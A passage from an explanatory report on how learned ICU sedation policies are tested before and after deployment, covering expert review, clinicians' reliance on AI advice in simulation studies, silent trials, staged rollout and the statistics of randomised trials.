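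Suppose that patient resembles the woman with heart failure and failing kidneys, with a mean pressure of 66 and a pain score of 5 out of 10. One plan keeps fentanyl at 50 micrograms an hour and propofol at 1.0 mg/kg/h. The other cuts the fentanyl to 25 and raises the propofol to 1.5. Three doctors, a nurse and a pharmacist, all from other hospitals, first write down their own doses. The doctors and the nurse would keep the fentanyl about where it is, and the pharmacist would reduce it.

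The five reviewers then rate the two plans. Four call the first acceptable and one is uncertain. The second plan is the policy's, and two call it unsafe, two are uncertain and one calls it acceptable. The reviewers' reasons are more informative than a simple vote, which would reject the policy's plan. Both reviewers who call it unsafe object to giving more propofol at a pressure of 66. Nobody calls the lower fentanyl dose dangerous in itself. Two reviewers fear it would leave the patient in pain, and the pharmacist supports it because the drug may be accumulating.

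The adjudicator therefore treats the two drugs separately. The developers add a limit on propofol increases when mean pressure is below 70. The policy receives no diagnoses, so the limit has to apply to every patient or depend on a flag that staff set for patients with heart failure.

It is still unclear whether the pharmacist's reason explains the policy's fentanyl recommendation. The developers can test this by changing creatinine and urine output, two of the policy's inputs that reflect kidney function, to normal values and checking whether the recommended fentanyl dose rises. If it doesn't, the pharmacist's reason does not explain the recommendation and gives no grounds for trusting the policy in the next patient with failing kidneys.

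Finally, the team opens the rest of the chart. A note typed at 6 p.m. records that staff turned the patient just before 2 p.m., which probably explains the pain score. The nurse knew this when choosing the dose, but neither the policy nor the reviewers did. Until a study gives better evidence, the developers have the policy defer whenever it would cut an opioid for a complex patient who is in pain.

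## The bedside clinician as the last check

Reviewers who judge a policy before deployment can spend an afternoon examining one hour of a patient's care. Once a hospital uses the policy for advice, the nurse or doctor at the bedside may have only a few minutes to judge a recommendation, and often nobody checks the dose after them. Experiments suggest that clinicians catch most grossly dangerous recommendations but miss many plausible errors and reject a good deal of sound advice.

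### A simulated ward round

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) tested this check on 38 intensive care physicians in a London simulation suite. Each physician saw six patients with sepsis. The room had a mannequin to examine, a vital signs monitor, a paper chart, a screen for the AI's advice and a bedside nurse, played by a researcher. The physician chose doses of fluid and vasopressor for the next hour, saw the AI's recommended doses and chose again. Finally, the physician said whether they would stop the AI's doses if a machine were about to give them.

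The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves instead of using a real AI, to keep the experiment standardised. Of the 228 recommendations, 152 were safe and 76 were unsafe, meaning an extreme overdose or underdose of one or both drugs. One unsafe recommendation was to sharply raise the vasopressor dose for a patient with infected, leaking heart valves and high blood pressure.

Physicians in the study stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The abstract gives 92% for the unsafe ones, but that figure also counts physicians who would have let the dose through but asked for a senior opinion. They never received one, so the 92% is right only if the senior physician would have refused the dose. That is likely but not certain, because the senior physicians in the study stopped only 83% of unsafe recommendations.

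Junior physicians stopped 79%, which was not significantly different. (The two groups were about equal in size, so their figures should average about 81%, not the reported 83%.) Juniors asked for a second opinion in 70% of cases and seniors in 28%.

Suppose a policy recommends 1,000 doses, of which 50 are unsafe, and clinicians respond as these physicians did. They would accept eight or nine of the unsafe doses and stop about 275 safe ones. Only about one in eight of the doses they stopped would be unsafe. Their review would still cut the unsafe share of accepted doses from 5% to 1.2%.

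Clinicians would stop 275 safe recommendations and about 41.5 unsafe ones, so that trade is worthwhile if an unsafe recommendation does, on average, more than about 6.6 times as much harm as a safe one does good. For a patient with as little reserve as the woman with heart failure, a dangerous dose could easily be that harmful. Many safe recommendations will also be close to what the clinician was going to do, so stopping them loses little benefit.

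The stop rate misses some of the influence of bad advice. Physicians changed their vasopressor dose by an average of 0.08 µg/kg/min after an unsafe recommendation and 0.01 after a safe one. A few physicians may have adopted most of an extreme dose, or many may have refused it but still moved towards it. In the second case, a nurse who had planned to give 1.0 mg/kg/h of propofol might refuse a recommendation of 3.0 but give 1.4, and the study would count that as a successful stop.

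Each physician also had one unsafe case in which the nurse made up to three scripted attempts to change their mind. Two of 38 physicians (5%), both junior, switched from stopping the dose to accepting it. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 18%. Real colleagues may be more persuasive than a script, especially if they are senior to the physician.

### Why the rates could differ on a real ward

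The researchers deliberately made the unsafe doses extreme, which probably made them easier to spot. In a pilot of the cases, other doctors agreed with the safe and unsafe labels 93% of the time. A policy that raised the woman's propofol from 1.0 to 1.5 mg/kg/h at a mean pressure of 66 would be much harder to catch, because 1.5 is an ordinary dose for most patients.

A third of the recommendations were unsafe, so the physicians had frequent reminders to be careful. If one in 200 were unsafe on a real ward, a nurse looking after one patient and receiving a recommendation every hour of a 12-hour shift would meet an unsafe one about every 17 shifts. After weeks of sensible advice, it would be natural to read it less critically. The researchers had also told the physicians that nobody had yet evaluated the system prospectively, whereas a hospital that has bought a system will probably present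 it more favourably.

The physicians had no time pressure and no other patients to attend to. The session took about an hour, so it could not show whether vigilance declines over months.

Real practice also has safeguards that the simulation lacked. Staff may have known a patient for days, and after changing a dose they can watch the blood pressure and reverse the change. Festor and colleagues asked for a single decision per patient, so a physician who accepted a bad dose could not see its effect.

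The results also come from doctors prescribing for sepsis. As the researchers acknowledge, intensive care doctors usually set a target and leave the nurse to adjust the dose. Advice on hourly sedation would go mainly to nurses, and the experiment included no nurses.

### Whether explanations helped

Developers often propose explanations as a safeguard, hoping that a clinician who receives bad advice will read the reasons for it, notice that they are weak or do not fit the patient, and reject the dose. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) examined whether physicians in the same simulation looked at the explanations more when the advice was unsafe.

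The physicians wore glasses that tracked their gaze, which worked well enough for analysis in 19 of the 38. The screen showed four explanations with each recommendation:

- how much better the model rated the recommended dose than the alternatives
- the predicted effect of the dose change on short-term mortality
- the five inputs that had most influenced the recommendation
- the three past cases that had most influenced it during training

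Physicians looked at the AI screen about 37% more often when the advice was unsafe, mostly at the recommendation itself. They looked at each explanation an average of 94 times when the advice was unsafe and 75 times when it was safe, but this difference was not statistically significant. They also didn't look back significantly more at the patient, the monitor or the chart. They evidently noticed something odd about the dose but showed little sign of looking for the reason.

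This is weak evidence against explanations. Nagendran and colleagues acknowledge that the study was too small to detect a moderate difference in attention. They also showed the same explanations for a patient whether the advice was safe or unsafe, so the explanations were not written to reveal what was wrong with the unsafe dose. Every physician saw all four explanations, so the study cannot show whether physicians would have rejected unsafe advice less often without them.

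A more basic reason for doubt is that the first two explanations come from the model's own predictions. If the model has overestimated the benefit of propofol in patients like the woman, these explanations will also show a large advantage over the alternatives and a predicted fall in mortality. A nurse who read them would have more reason to accept the mistake.

The past cases, by contrast, could reveal that the recommendation is based on patients with healthy hearts. Yet physicians rated this explanation the least useful of the four, at 1.4 out of 4, compared with 3.2 for explanations in general. It contained more text than some of the others, which may have put them off. Physicians' ratings did not correlate with how much they looked at each explanation, so the ratings are a poor guide to which explanations to keep.

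In another experiment, *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, Jacobs and colleagues (2021) gave clinicians written cases of depression with a correct recommendation, an incorrect one or none, and varied the explanation. Nagendran and colleagues report that the explanations also failed to protect them from deliberately poor advice. They cite a study of non-clinicians in which explanations, good or bad, made advice more influential. If clinicians react the same way, a persuasive explanation could weaken the bedside check.

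### When wrong advice looks plausible

Wrong advice has done much more damage in experiments where the error was less obvious than an extreme dose. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

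Nurses may be just as vulnerable. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) reports on a study by Morey, Rayo and Woods, published in *npj Digital Medicine*, of 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. Each participant rated how worried they were about the patient in each of ten real intensive care cases. They had no help on some cases, and on others they saw a predicted risk of an emergency, highlighting of the relevant data, or both.

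The researchers measured how well participants distinguished emergencies from other cases. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025), an essay by the study's researchers, reports that participants did 53–67% better than without help when the predictions were most accurate and 96–120% worse when they were most misleading. If participants without help rated emergencies 3 points higher than other patients, a 100% fall would leave no difference between the two groups, and a 120% fall would mean that participants with help rated emergencies 0.6 points lower.

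The algorithm did poorly on some cases that participants handled easily alone, but they did not reliably overrule it there. Highlighting the relevant data hardly changed the effect of a wrong prediction, even when the data contradicted that prediction. Most participants were undergraduates working through cases remotely, so experienced nurses beside a patient may do better. But the study is a reason not to assume that a nurse who would get a case right alone will still get it right after seeing bad advice.

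*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether physicians learn from experience that an AI system is unreliable. It reports two online experiments, with 105 and 118 physicians, in which an AI supposedly classified fictitious patients as highly or less sensitive to a new drug. Physicians decided whether to treat each of 60 patients in turn and learned immediately whether that patient had recovered. The drug worked equally well in both groups, so the labels were meaningless.

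In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, 70% recovered either way, so the drug had no effect. Afterwards, physicians rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100.

| Experiment | Measure | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled less sensitive | Correct rating for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective drug | Patients treated | 89% | 56% | – |
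| Effective drug | Rated effectiveness | 69.5 | 51 | 50 |
| Useless drug | Patients treated | 78% | 37% | – |
| Useless drug | Rated effectiveness | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

In the first experiment, physicians treated about ten fewer of the 30 patients labelled less sensitive than of the 30 labelled highly sensitive. Since the drug raised the chance of recovery by 50 percentage points, the false label led to about five fewer recoveries in that group. Physicians who trusted the label also treated fewer of the patients whose responses could have shown them it was wrong.

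The experiments had no group without AI labels, so they cannot show that physicians trust an AI's label more than a label from another source. Relying on the label was reasonable at first because the physicians knew nothing else about the disease. Some secondary accounts overstate the study. An AI-generated entry in OECD's *Physicians Over-Trust Faulty AI Recommendations in Clinical Decision-Making* classifies it as an incident that harmed patients, although no real patients took part.

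Learning would be harder at the bedside. The physicians in Vinas and colleagues' study saw 60 outcomes in a row, each immediate and unambiguous. A nurse may care for a few patients a year like the woman, and if one of them deteriorates, the cause could be the propofol, the pneumonia or the failing heart. A hospital therefore can't rely on staff to discover from experience that a policy is unsafe in rare cases.

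### Relying too much and too little

Clinicians sometimes trust advice too much and sometimes reject it too much, which researchers call *overreliance* and *underreliance*. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* reviewed 57 studies and found ten that described harmful effects of trust, such as clinicians accepting incorrect recommendations. Others described clinicians dismissing alerts, or losing trust sharply after seeing an error even though the system was performing within the expected range.

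How much clinicians rely on AI advice seems to depend on the user and the task. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study mainly of nurses, participants accepted half of the incorrect recommendations, even though on average they trusted them less than the correct ones. The study contrasts this with work by Küper and colleagues on 223 dermatologists, who mostly relied on their own judgment of skin images. Asking staff whether they trust a system is therefore a poor substitute for observing how they use its advice.

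Nagendran and colleagues suggest that underreliance is the less dangerous mistake in medicine, because the patient still receives the current standard of care. This is a fair argument for caution when a system is new. But a hospital that accepts underreliance indefinitely pays for a system and adds to its nurses' work without improving on usual care.

### Telling a better idea from a dangerous one

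A learned policy can improve care only when its recommendation differs from the nurse's, but a difference is also the main warning that something has gone wrong. Festor and colleagues call this the "mysterious oracle dilemma". An AI's advice may be better on average but occasionally harmful, and users who get no context have to work out whether a particular recommendation is one of the harmful ones.

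A nurse, like the expert reviewers before deployment, is a useful check only if she is more likely to reject a harmful departure than a helpful one. Festor and colleagues' results don't show whether physicians can do this. The physicians in their experiment clearly separated extreme doses from safe ones, but no recommendation they saw was both unfamiliar and known to be better than usual care. They stopped 29% of safe recommendations, and might stop more of those that were good but unfamiliar. Physicians given identical information also chose very different doses before seeing any advice, so some of those stops probably reflect ordinary differences in practice.

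The nurse's best evidence is information missing from the policy's inputs, such as the woman's grimace when staff turned her. But her judgment and the policy's recommendation are not fully independent, because she records some of those inputs. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* describes an experiment in which 20 operators scanned the same five patients with an AI system, whose accuracy ranged from 40% to 100% depending on the operator. Similarly, if a nurse mistakes pain for agitation and charts it as agitation, the policy may recommend more sedative, which she could take as confirmation.

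### What the system should require

For sedation advice, the system should give no recommendation by default. The screen should stay empty until the policy has enough evidence to advise and, for any dose change, until the nurse has entered what she would give. The order form should never be pre-filled with the policy's dose, so that no one can accept it by doing nothing. Festor and colleagues' physicians also chose a dose first, whereas Vinas and colleagues' physicians saw the AI's label before deciding. That difference may partly explain the better result in Festor and colleagues' study, but the tasks were too different to tell. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a review, also recommends an independent first assessment.

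The system should flag unusual recommendations, such as a dose outside the range that clinicians usually gave to similar patients. Suppose 50 of 1,000 recommendations are unsafe, and the system flags 40 of those and 60 of the 950 safe ones. The nurse then knows that 40% of flagged recommendations are unsafe, compared with 5% overall. A 20-bed unit that gets one recommendation per bed each hour would see 48 flags a day, or two an hour, which is probably manageable.

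But staff may relax when there is no flag, and ten of the unsafe recommendations would not be flagged. The flag should also name something to check. A message such as "Mean pressure is 66 and this raises propofol" gives the nurse a reason to go back to the patient, which the physicians in Festor and colleagues' study rarely did on their own. That study did not compare advice with and without flags. A useful test would focus on moderate errors, since physicians already noticed extreme doses.

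For a flagged dose, the nurse should also see evidence from similar patients. For the woman, the screen could show how many patients with heart failure, failing kidneys and a pressure below 70 received a similar rise in propofol, and how many of them then had dangerously low pressure. "Three patients, one with low pressure" would show the nurse how little data the policy has for such cases. The display should not present these figures as the effect of the dose, because clinicians chose which patients received it.

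Researchers have partly tested this idea. In a study by Nagendran and colleagues, physicians gave past cases a low rating, but the study did not measure whether those cases improved decisions. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* compared a standard clinical score with an AI whose output was explained using example cases. Clinicians recommended a confirmatory test for 40% of patients without strep throat when they saw the examples and 30% when they saw the score, a difference that was not statistically significant. Neither study showed clinicians how many similar patients had received a given dose, the number that matters most in a rare case.

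The hospital should require a second opinion above a set level of risk. If staff decide when to ask for one, they could make far too many requests. In Festor and colleagues' study, physicians wanted senior help in 57% of cases after unsafe advice and 36% after safe advice. At those rates, staff on the 20-bed unit would make about 178 requests a day, although the physicians had wanted help in 40% of cases before seeing any advice. Requiring a second opinion only when a nurse wants to accept a flagged dose would mean at most 48 requests a day.

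If two people each miss 17% of unsafe doses independently, about 3% of unsafe doses will get past both of them. In practice, they will tend to miss the same doses, particularly if the first person explains why the dose seems fine. The second person should therefore choose a dose before hearing the first person's view or seeing the policy's recommendation. The nurse should follow the unit's usual protocol while waiting for the second opinion. Festor and colleagues recorded requests for help but did not test what a second opinion would have changed.

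Finally, staff should record the reason for an override. Most cases would fit a short list of reasons, such as pain rather than agitation, a wrong reading, a limit on treatment or a dose that seems too high, with space for anything else. The thyroid review recommends recording the clinician's first decision, the AI's advice and the final decision. This would show when the advice turned a good decision into a bad one, though the design is untested. Researchers can use these records in clinical studies to monitor how people and the policy work together.

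Asking for reasons only when staff refuse advice could do harm, because a busy nurse has an incentive to accept if accepting takes one click and refusing takes a form. The system should also ask for a reason whenever she accepts a flagged dose.

A simulation could compare versions of the system with and without each of these features, but it would need to be larger than the existing one. Researchers would need about 210 unsafe cases per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the stop rate from 83% to 92%. With two unsafe cases per participant, each version would require somewhat more than 105 nurses or doctors, because each person's two answers will be related. As in an expert review, the cases should include moderate errors as well as unfamiliar doses that good trial evidence supports. Otherwise, a design that taught staff to refuse everything unusual would get a perfect score.

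## Clinical studies, from silent running to controlled trials

Simulations can show how clinicians respond to a policy's advice, but only studies in hospitals can show whether the advice helps patients. Very few learned policies have reached that stage. Of the 50 healthcare studies that Frost and colleagues reviewed, only three tested their policy in people, and two more used simulated patients.

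The three human studies covered insulin for type 2 diabetes, brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease, and a digital treatment for incontinence after prostate surgery. None was in intensive care. None of the review's six studies of sedation or pain relief went beyond retrospective evaluation. They include those by Prasad, Yu, Lopez-Martinez, Eghbali and Lee and their colleagues.

Researchers have tested other kinds of decision support in intensive care more thoroughly. Munoz, Fernandez-Araujo and Ruiz-Cacho (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and computerized decision support in adult intensive care*, found ten randomised trials with about 100,000 patients. In eight trials, the system improved at least one measure of the care process, such as how early staff recognised deterioration. Only two trials reported lower mortality, and both tested systems that predict which patients are at risk,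 not systems that choose doses. A sedation policy could therefore keep patients closer to their target sedation level without changing how long they stay or whether they survive.

### Automated sedation without learning

Engineers have automated propofol for decades, nearly always with conventional controllers. The most common type is the proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, which sets the infusion from the error *e*, the gap between the measured depth of sedation and the target:

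infusion = K₁ × e + K₂ × (sum of past errors) + K₃ × (rate of change of e)

The designers choose the target and the three constants. Such a controller departs from a nurse mainly by adjusting the dose more often. A learned policy may select a different treatment altogether, as policy B did when it replaced opioids with propofol. Evidence that a controller can hold a target safely is therefore weak evidence that a learned policy has chosen the right treatment.

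Le Guen, Liu and colleagues ran the most relevant trial of a conventional controller, reported in *Automated sedation outperforms manual administration of propofol and remifentanil* (2012). They randomised 31 patients in a Paris ICU who had multiple organ failure after surgery and needed deep sedation. A PID controller adjusted propofol and remifentanil, a very short-acting opioid, for about half of them, and nurses followed a written procedure for the rest. The target in both groups was a bispectral index of 40 to 60, the usual range for general anaesthesia. Monitors calculate this index, which runs from 0 to 100, from the brain's electrical activity.

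| Result in the 29 patients analysed | Controller | Nurses |
|---|---|---|
| Median time in the target range | 77% | 36% |
| Median propofol dose, mg/kg/h | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| Median changes to the propofol target per hour | 31 | 2 |
| Average highest propofol target, µg/mL | 3.6 | 1.6 |
| Average highest remifentanil target, ng/mL | 9.6 | 1.6 |
| Deaths within 28 days | 2 of 15 | 4 of 14 |

The controller used about half as much propofol, and staff reduced or stopped blood-pressure drugs more often in its patients. The result is more informative than one from healthy patients because these patients were very sick, many with chronic kidney failure. But the controller's peak doses were much higher. A peak lasting a few minutes may be harmless, or it may be more than a patient with a failing heart can tolerate, and 15 patients are too few to tell.

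The main outcome also favoured the controller, which steered by the same index that the researchers used to judge it. Scores on a bedside sedation scale did not differ. Both groups had periods of almost flat brain activity, a sign of very deep sedation, during roughly 40% of the time. Sedation during the trial lasted a median of 18 hours with the controller, and the researchers capped propofol at 48 hours. Le Guen and colleagues acknowledge that the trial was too short and too small to measure effects on withdrawal, later thinking ability or time to breathing-tube removal. The trial's sedation target was also much deeper than the light sedation that guidelines now favour for most patients.

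Most other trials cover shorter periods. Liu, Li and colleagues (2015), in *Closed-Loop Control Better than Open-Loop Control of Profofol TCI Guided by BIS*, randomised 180 patients having surgery. *Behavior of a dual closed-loop controller of propofol and remifentanil* (2020) reports on 19 patients sedated for a median of 139 minutes after heart surgery. The woman with heart failure may need sedation for a week, long enough for drugs to accumulate, tolerance to develop and her kidneys to get better or worse.

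SEDASYS, a device from Johnson & Johnson, went further commercially than any of these systems. It gave propofol to relatively healthy adults having a colonoscopy or upper endoscopy, and American regulators approved it in 2013. Clinicians chose the infusion rate, and the device could reduce or stop the drug when its monitors suggested oversedation. The company stopped selling it in 2016 after poor sales. SEDASYS is a precedent for automating sedation within tight limits on who receives it and for how long, but it followed fixed rules, so the precedent does not extend to letting a learned policy depart from clinicians in complex patients.

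### Learned sedation policies in people

In *Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Propofol Anesthesia*, Moore, Pyeatt and colleagues (2014) developed a learned policy to control propofol and tested it in simulated patients, then in healthy volunteers. Its control was more accurate and stable than other anaesthesia studies had reported.

This is good evidence that a learned policy can control propofol in a person. But the comparison with those other studies is much weaker than a randomised one, because they involved different people and conditions. The volunteers also had no organ failure, underwent no surgery and received no other sedatives, and the program had a single measurable target. Moore and colleagues call for more rigorous clinical study.

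More recent work has mostly stayed in simulation. *A Systematic Literature Review of Precision Anesthesia Through Machine Learning* tabulates three reinforcement-learning systems for anaesthetic dosing, from 2023 and 2025, all of them simulation studies. The nearest registered ICU trial, NCT06187545, which Syfrah lists, compares a prototype closed-loop propofol system with usual practice in deeply sedated patients on ventilators. It aims to keep patients deeply sedated on the lowest possible dose, and its summary describes automated control but no learned policy. A learned policy for days of ICU sedation therefore still has to go through every stage of clinical testing.

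### The stages

The table sets out a cautious sequence. At each stage, the team should write down the conditions for stopping before it sees any results.

| Stage | What it shows about deviations | What it can't show | What should stop progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent trial | How often the policy disagrees with staff on live data, and in which patients | What the policy's doses would have done | Failed hazard tests, unreliable data, or far more deviations than past records predicted |
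| Advice, with approval of each dose | Which deviations staff accept, and what happens next | The effect of refused doses, or whether accepted ones beat usual care | Staff accept dangerous doses, or refuse nearly everything |
| Limited use in well-supported patients | Whether accepted deviations cause early harm in common kinds of patient | Anything about patients for whom the policy defers | More low blood pressure or self-removed breathing tubes than usual |
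| Randomised trial | The average effect of giving staff the policy | Rare harms, and effects in small groups unless the design allows for them | Harm overall or in a named group, or no worthwhile benefit |
| Wider use | Deviations, overrides and near misses across many hospitals | Whether the policy caused a change in outcomes, if there is no comparison group | A withdrawal trigger |

### What a silent trial reveals

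In a silent trial, the policy receives live patient data and logs a recommendation every hour, but the people treating the patient never see it. Suppose that at 2 p.m. it recommends raising the woman's propofol from 1.0 to 1.5 mg/kg/h. Her nurse leaves it at 1.0, and at 3 p.m. the woman's mean arterial pressure is 64 mmHg.

The log now contains a deviation and the patient's blood pressure after the *nurse's* dose. After the policy's dose, her pressure might have been 55, or the extra propofol might have calmed her with little harm. Logging another 10,000 patients would give a more precise deviation rate, but would never show what her pressure would have been. The trial also never tests a series of the policy's own doses, and neither does a replay of old records.

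A silent trial still provides evidence that past records can't, because the system runs on only the data available at the time. A laboratory result timestamped 1 p.m. may not reach the system until 2.40 p.m., and a nurse may chart a pain score an hour late. In the records, both appear to have been available at 2 p.m. The live system makes its 2 p.m. recommendation without them, which may make that recommendation worse.

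Researchers can also ask staff about a deviation while they still remember the patient. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that progress notes gave no reason for specific treatment decisions. A researcher who phones the unit at 2.15 p.m. might learn that staff had just turned the woman, which would explain her grimace. Asking only about disagreements or revealing the policy's dose could influence later treatment, so the researcher should also ask about hours of agreement and not disclose the dose.

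The trial can test predictions too. If the developers have a model of how blood pressure responds to propofol, they can compare the pressure it predicts for the dose the nurse actually gave with the pressure measured an hour later. If the model predicts badly for ordinary doses, there is little reason to trust it about unusual ones, though good predictions wouldn't prove that it is right about other doses.

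Complex patients accumulate slowly. A unit that ventilates 1,000 patients a year will see only 20 complex patients if they make up 2% of the total. If the policy made no dangerous recommendations for 60 such patients over three years of silent running, it could still make them for up to about 5% of complex patients. Several hospitals together could reach 60 patients sooner if they define complexity the same way. The team also needs a rule for intervening if it finds an immediate danger in the log, such as a pump set to ten times the intended rate.

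### An insulin policy with a doctor approving the doses

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, tested a learned dosing policy in steps, starting with records and ending with patients. They developed it using the records of 12,981 hospital patients in Shanghai. They trained it with a simulated patient, which predicted blood sugar after each dose, and a penalty for departing from doctors' doses.

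The evaluation started with expert review. For 40 past patients, the policy's insulin doses differed from an expert panel's by an average of 1.18 units, compared with 1.46 for junior doctors, 1.27 for intermediate ones and 0.95 for senior ones. At another hospital, a blinded panel preferred the policy's plan to the treating doctors' about 65% of the time.

Doctors then judged 40 of the policy's plans at the bedside and could use them in treatment. When they repeated the review at least two weeks later, they adopted 77.5%, considerably more than in the first review. Wang and colleagues interpret this as growing trust. They may well be right, but familiarity could raise adoption whether or not the advice was good.

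In the final step, 16 patients received the policy's doses for up to five days. A doctor confirmed the regimen twice a day and could reject it. Doctors adopted 90.2% of the recommendations.

| Outcome | First 24 hours | Last 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Mean blood sugar, mmol/L | 11.1 | 8.6 |
| Time in the target range (3.9–10.0) | 61.4% | 85.5% |
| Time below 3.9 | 1.2% | 1.3% |

No patient had severe low blood sugar. The trial shows that a policy learned from records can work on a hospital ward, under supervision, without obvious harm. That is an achievement, because few learned policies have been tried in patients.

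The trial had no comparison group, so it doesn't show that the policy did better than doctors would have. Blood sugar usually improves in hospital, where patients eat standard meals and get close attention. When planning the size of the trial, the researchers assumed from earlier patients that doctors' own adjustments would lower blood sugar by 2.5 mmol/L from about 11, and it fell by the same amount under the policy.

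The trial also provides little evidence about rare or complex patients. The researchers had developed the policy on patients without acute illness or surgery, excluding those on insulin pumps or steroids. The trial excluded people over 75 and those with severe swelling, planned surgery or a diabetic emergency. None of the 16 patients had a severe episode, but the true rate could still be as high as 17%.

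Doctors refused about 10% of the recommendations. If these were the largest deviations, the results apply to a policy without its riskiest recommendations. An overall adoption rate doesn't show whether this happened, so a sedation study should report adoption by size of deviation and by case complexity. Doctors' approval would also be much harder to sustain for sedation, because an hourly policy would require 24 decisions a day for each patient, whereas Wang and colleagues' doctors made two.

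### Starting with the best-supported patients

If supervised advice goes well, a hospital could make it routine for the kinds of patients best represented in the records. For sedation, these might be adults with healthy hearts and kidneys, a mean arterial pressure above 75 mmHg and no unusual drugs. The system should check eligibility every hour, because a patient who qualifies may develop septic shock within a day.

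Limited use can reveal practical faults while patients still have some physiological reserve. For example, nurses may enter pain scores less often once a screen displays a dose, or the policy may recommend so many small changes that nurses stop reading them. A hospital can compare the rates of low blood pressure, self-removed breathing tubes and urgent calls for help with its usual rates. These comparisons can detect a large, early harm, but a change in staffing or patient mix could hide a small one.

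Most evidence from this stage comes from common cases, where it is needed least. A thousand good outcomes in patients with healthy hearts would not show that the policy is safe for the woman. The hospital could extend the policy one condition at a time, first to patients with kidney failure and healthy hearts, then to those with heart failure and healthy kidneys. Even if it succeeded in both groups, patients with both conditions would need their own study, because failing kidneys can make a drug last longer while a failing heart makes its effects more dangerous.

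### Randomising where the policy and clinicians differ

A randomised trial rules out *confounding by indication* as the explanation for a difference in outcomes, which a silent trial can't do. Chance decides whose staff receive the policy's advice, so the two groups should be alike on average, even in ways that nobody recorded.

A similar kind of system for insulin has already been through a trial. *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* (Ying, Fan and colleagues, 2025) compared AI-assisted dosing with dosing by senior doctors in several hospitals. According to summaries by JoVE and epocrates, the 149 patients spent 76.4% of the time in the target range with the system and 73.6% with doctors alone. The difference was 2.7 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −2.7 to 8.0. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept a loss of up to 6 points, so the system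 met their criterion.

That result is much stronger than Wang and colleagues' before-and-after comparison, but it is still an average. If 15 of the 149 patients were complex, the interval for them alone would extend about 17 points either way. EMJ's *Is AI Safe and Effective in T2D Insulin Titration?* notes that the trial covered only five days and that its patients had relatively well-controlled diabetes. AJMC (2025) quotes the researchers calling for studies in specific groups of patients.

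A sedation trial faces a further difficulty. If the policy and clinicians agree about most patients, most of the trial compares usual care with itself. Suppose the policy changes treatment in only 5% of patients and cuts their mortality from 30% to 20%. If everyone else's mortality is also 30%, the overall rate falls only to 29.5%. The number of patients needed in each group is roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

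where p₁ and p₂ are the two death rates, and 7.85 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a fall from 30% to 29.5% would take about 131,000 patients in each group. Detecting a fall from 30% to 20% takes about 290.

The trial could therefore run the policy silently for everyone and randomise a patient only when a clinically important departure first appears. This is a form of *enrichment*, which means recruiting more of the patients whose data help answer the question. The team would have to screen about 11,600 patients to find 580 with such a departure, but the trial would test the departures directly. It should include only departures where experts consider both the policy's choice and the clinician's reasonable, since nobody should randomise a patient to a plainly dangerous dose.

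When a trial randomises individual patients, a nurse who sees the policy's advice for one patient may follow it for another who is supposed to get usual care. Randomising whole units avoids this but requires more patients, because patients in the same unit tend to have similar outcomes. With 100 patients per unit and a correlation of 0.02 between their outcomes, the trial would need about three times as many patients as one that randomised individuals.

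### How a successful trial can miss harm

Suppose a trial enrolls 2,000 patients, half with the policy and half without, and 5% of each group are complex cases. The policy helps most patients but harms those with complex cases.

| Patients | Deaths under usual care | Deaths with the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Others | 285 of 950 (30%) | 228 of 950 (24%) |
| Complex | 20 of 50 (40%) | 26 of 50 (52%) |
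| All | 305 of 1,000 (30.5%) | 254 of 1,000 (25.4%) |

Overall mortality falls by a statistically significant five percentage points, and the hospital might reasonably adopt the policy for everyone. Among complex patients, mortality rises by 12 points, but the 95% interval runs from a fall of about 7 points to a rise of about 31. A trial of this size would detect a true 12-point increase in these patients' mortality only about 23% of the time.

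A better test compares the policy's effect in complex patients with its effect in the rest, which the trial estimates precisely. Even this test would detect a difference only about 43% of the time here, so finding no significant harm in complex patients would be a poor reason to include them.

Enrichment can help with this too. The trial needs about 270 complex patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the 12-point harm. It could recruit them at a higher rate until they made up about 27% of the 2,000. The analysts would then have to weight the overall result so that complex patients counted for their usual 5%.

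*Stratification* means randomising complex patients separately, so that equal numbers get the policy and usual care. Without it, 100 complex patients would split 60–40 or worse about 6% of the time. Stratification prevents such splits but doesn't add patients, so it can't make up for a group that is too small. The team has to define the group before the trial starts, because anyone who searches enough groups afterwards will find one that, by chance, seems to benefit or suffer.

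*Stopping rules* limit how many patients a harmful policy reaches. An independent committee reviews the results at planned points and can stop the trial for everyone or only for complex patients. If it checked five times and stopped whenever a result was significant at the usual 5% level, a harmless policy would have about a 14% chance of being stopped. Each check therefore needs a stricter threshold. Stopping for harm could still require less evidence than stopping for benefit, because continuing too long is worse when the dose is harmful.

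Deaths may come too late and too rarely to alert a trial's monitoring committee to harm. Low blood pressure within an hour of a dose change is a faster signal. If it occurred in 10% of complex patients under usual care and 30% with the policy, about 60 patients in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference. The committee should see these figures separately for complex patients, since the average across all patients could look fine even if the policy harmed this group.

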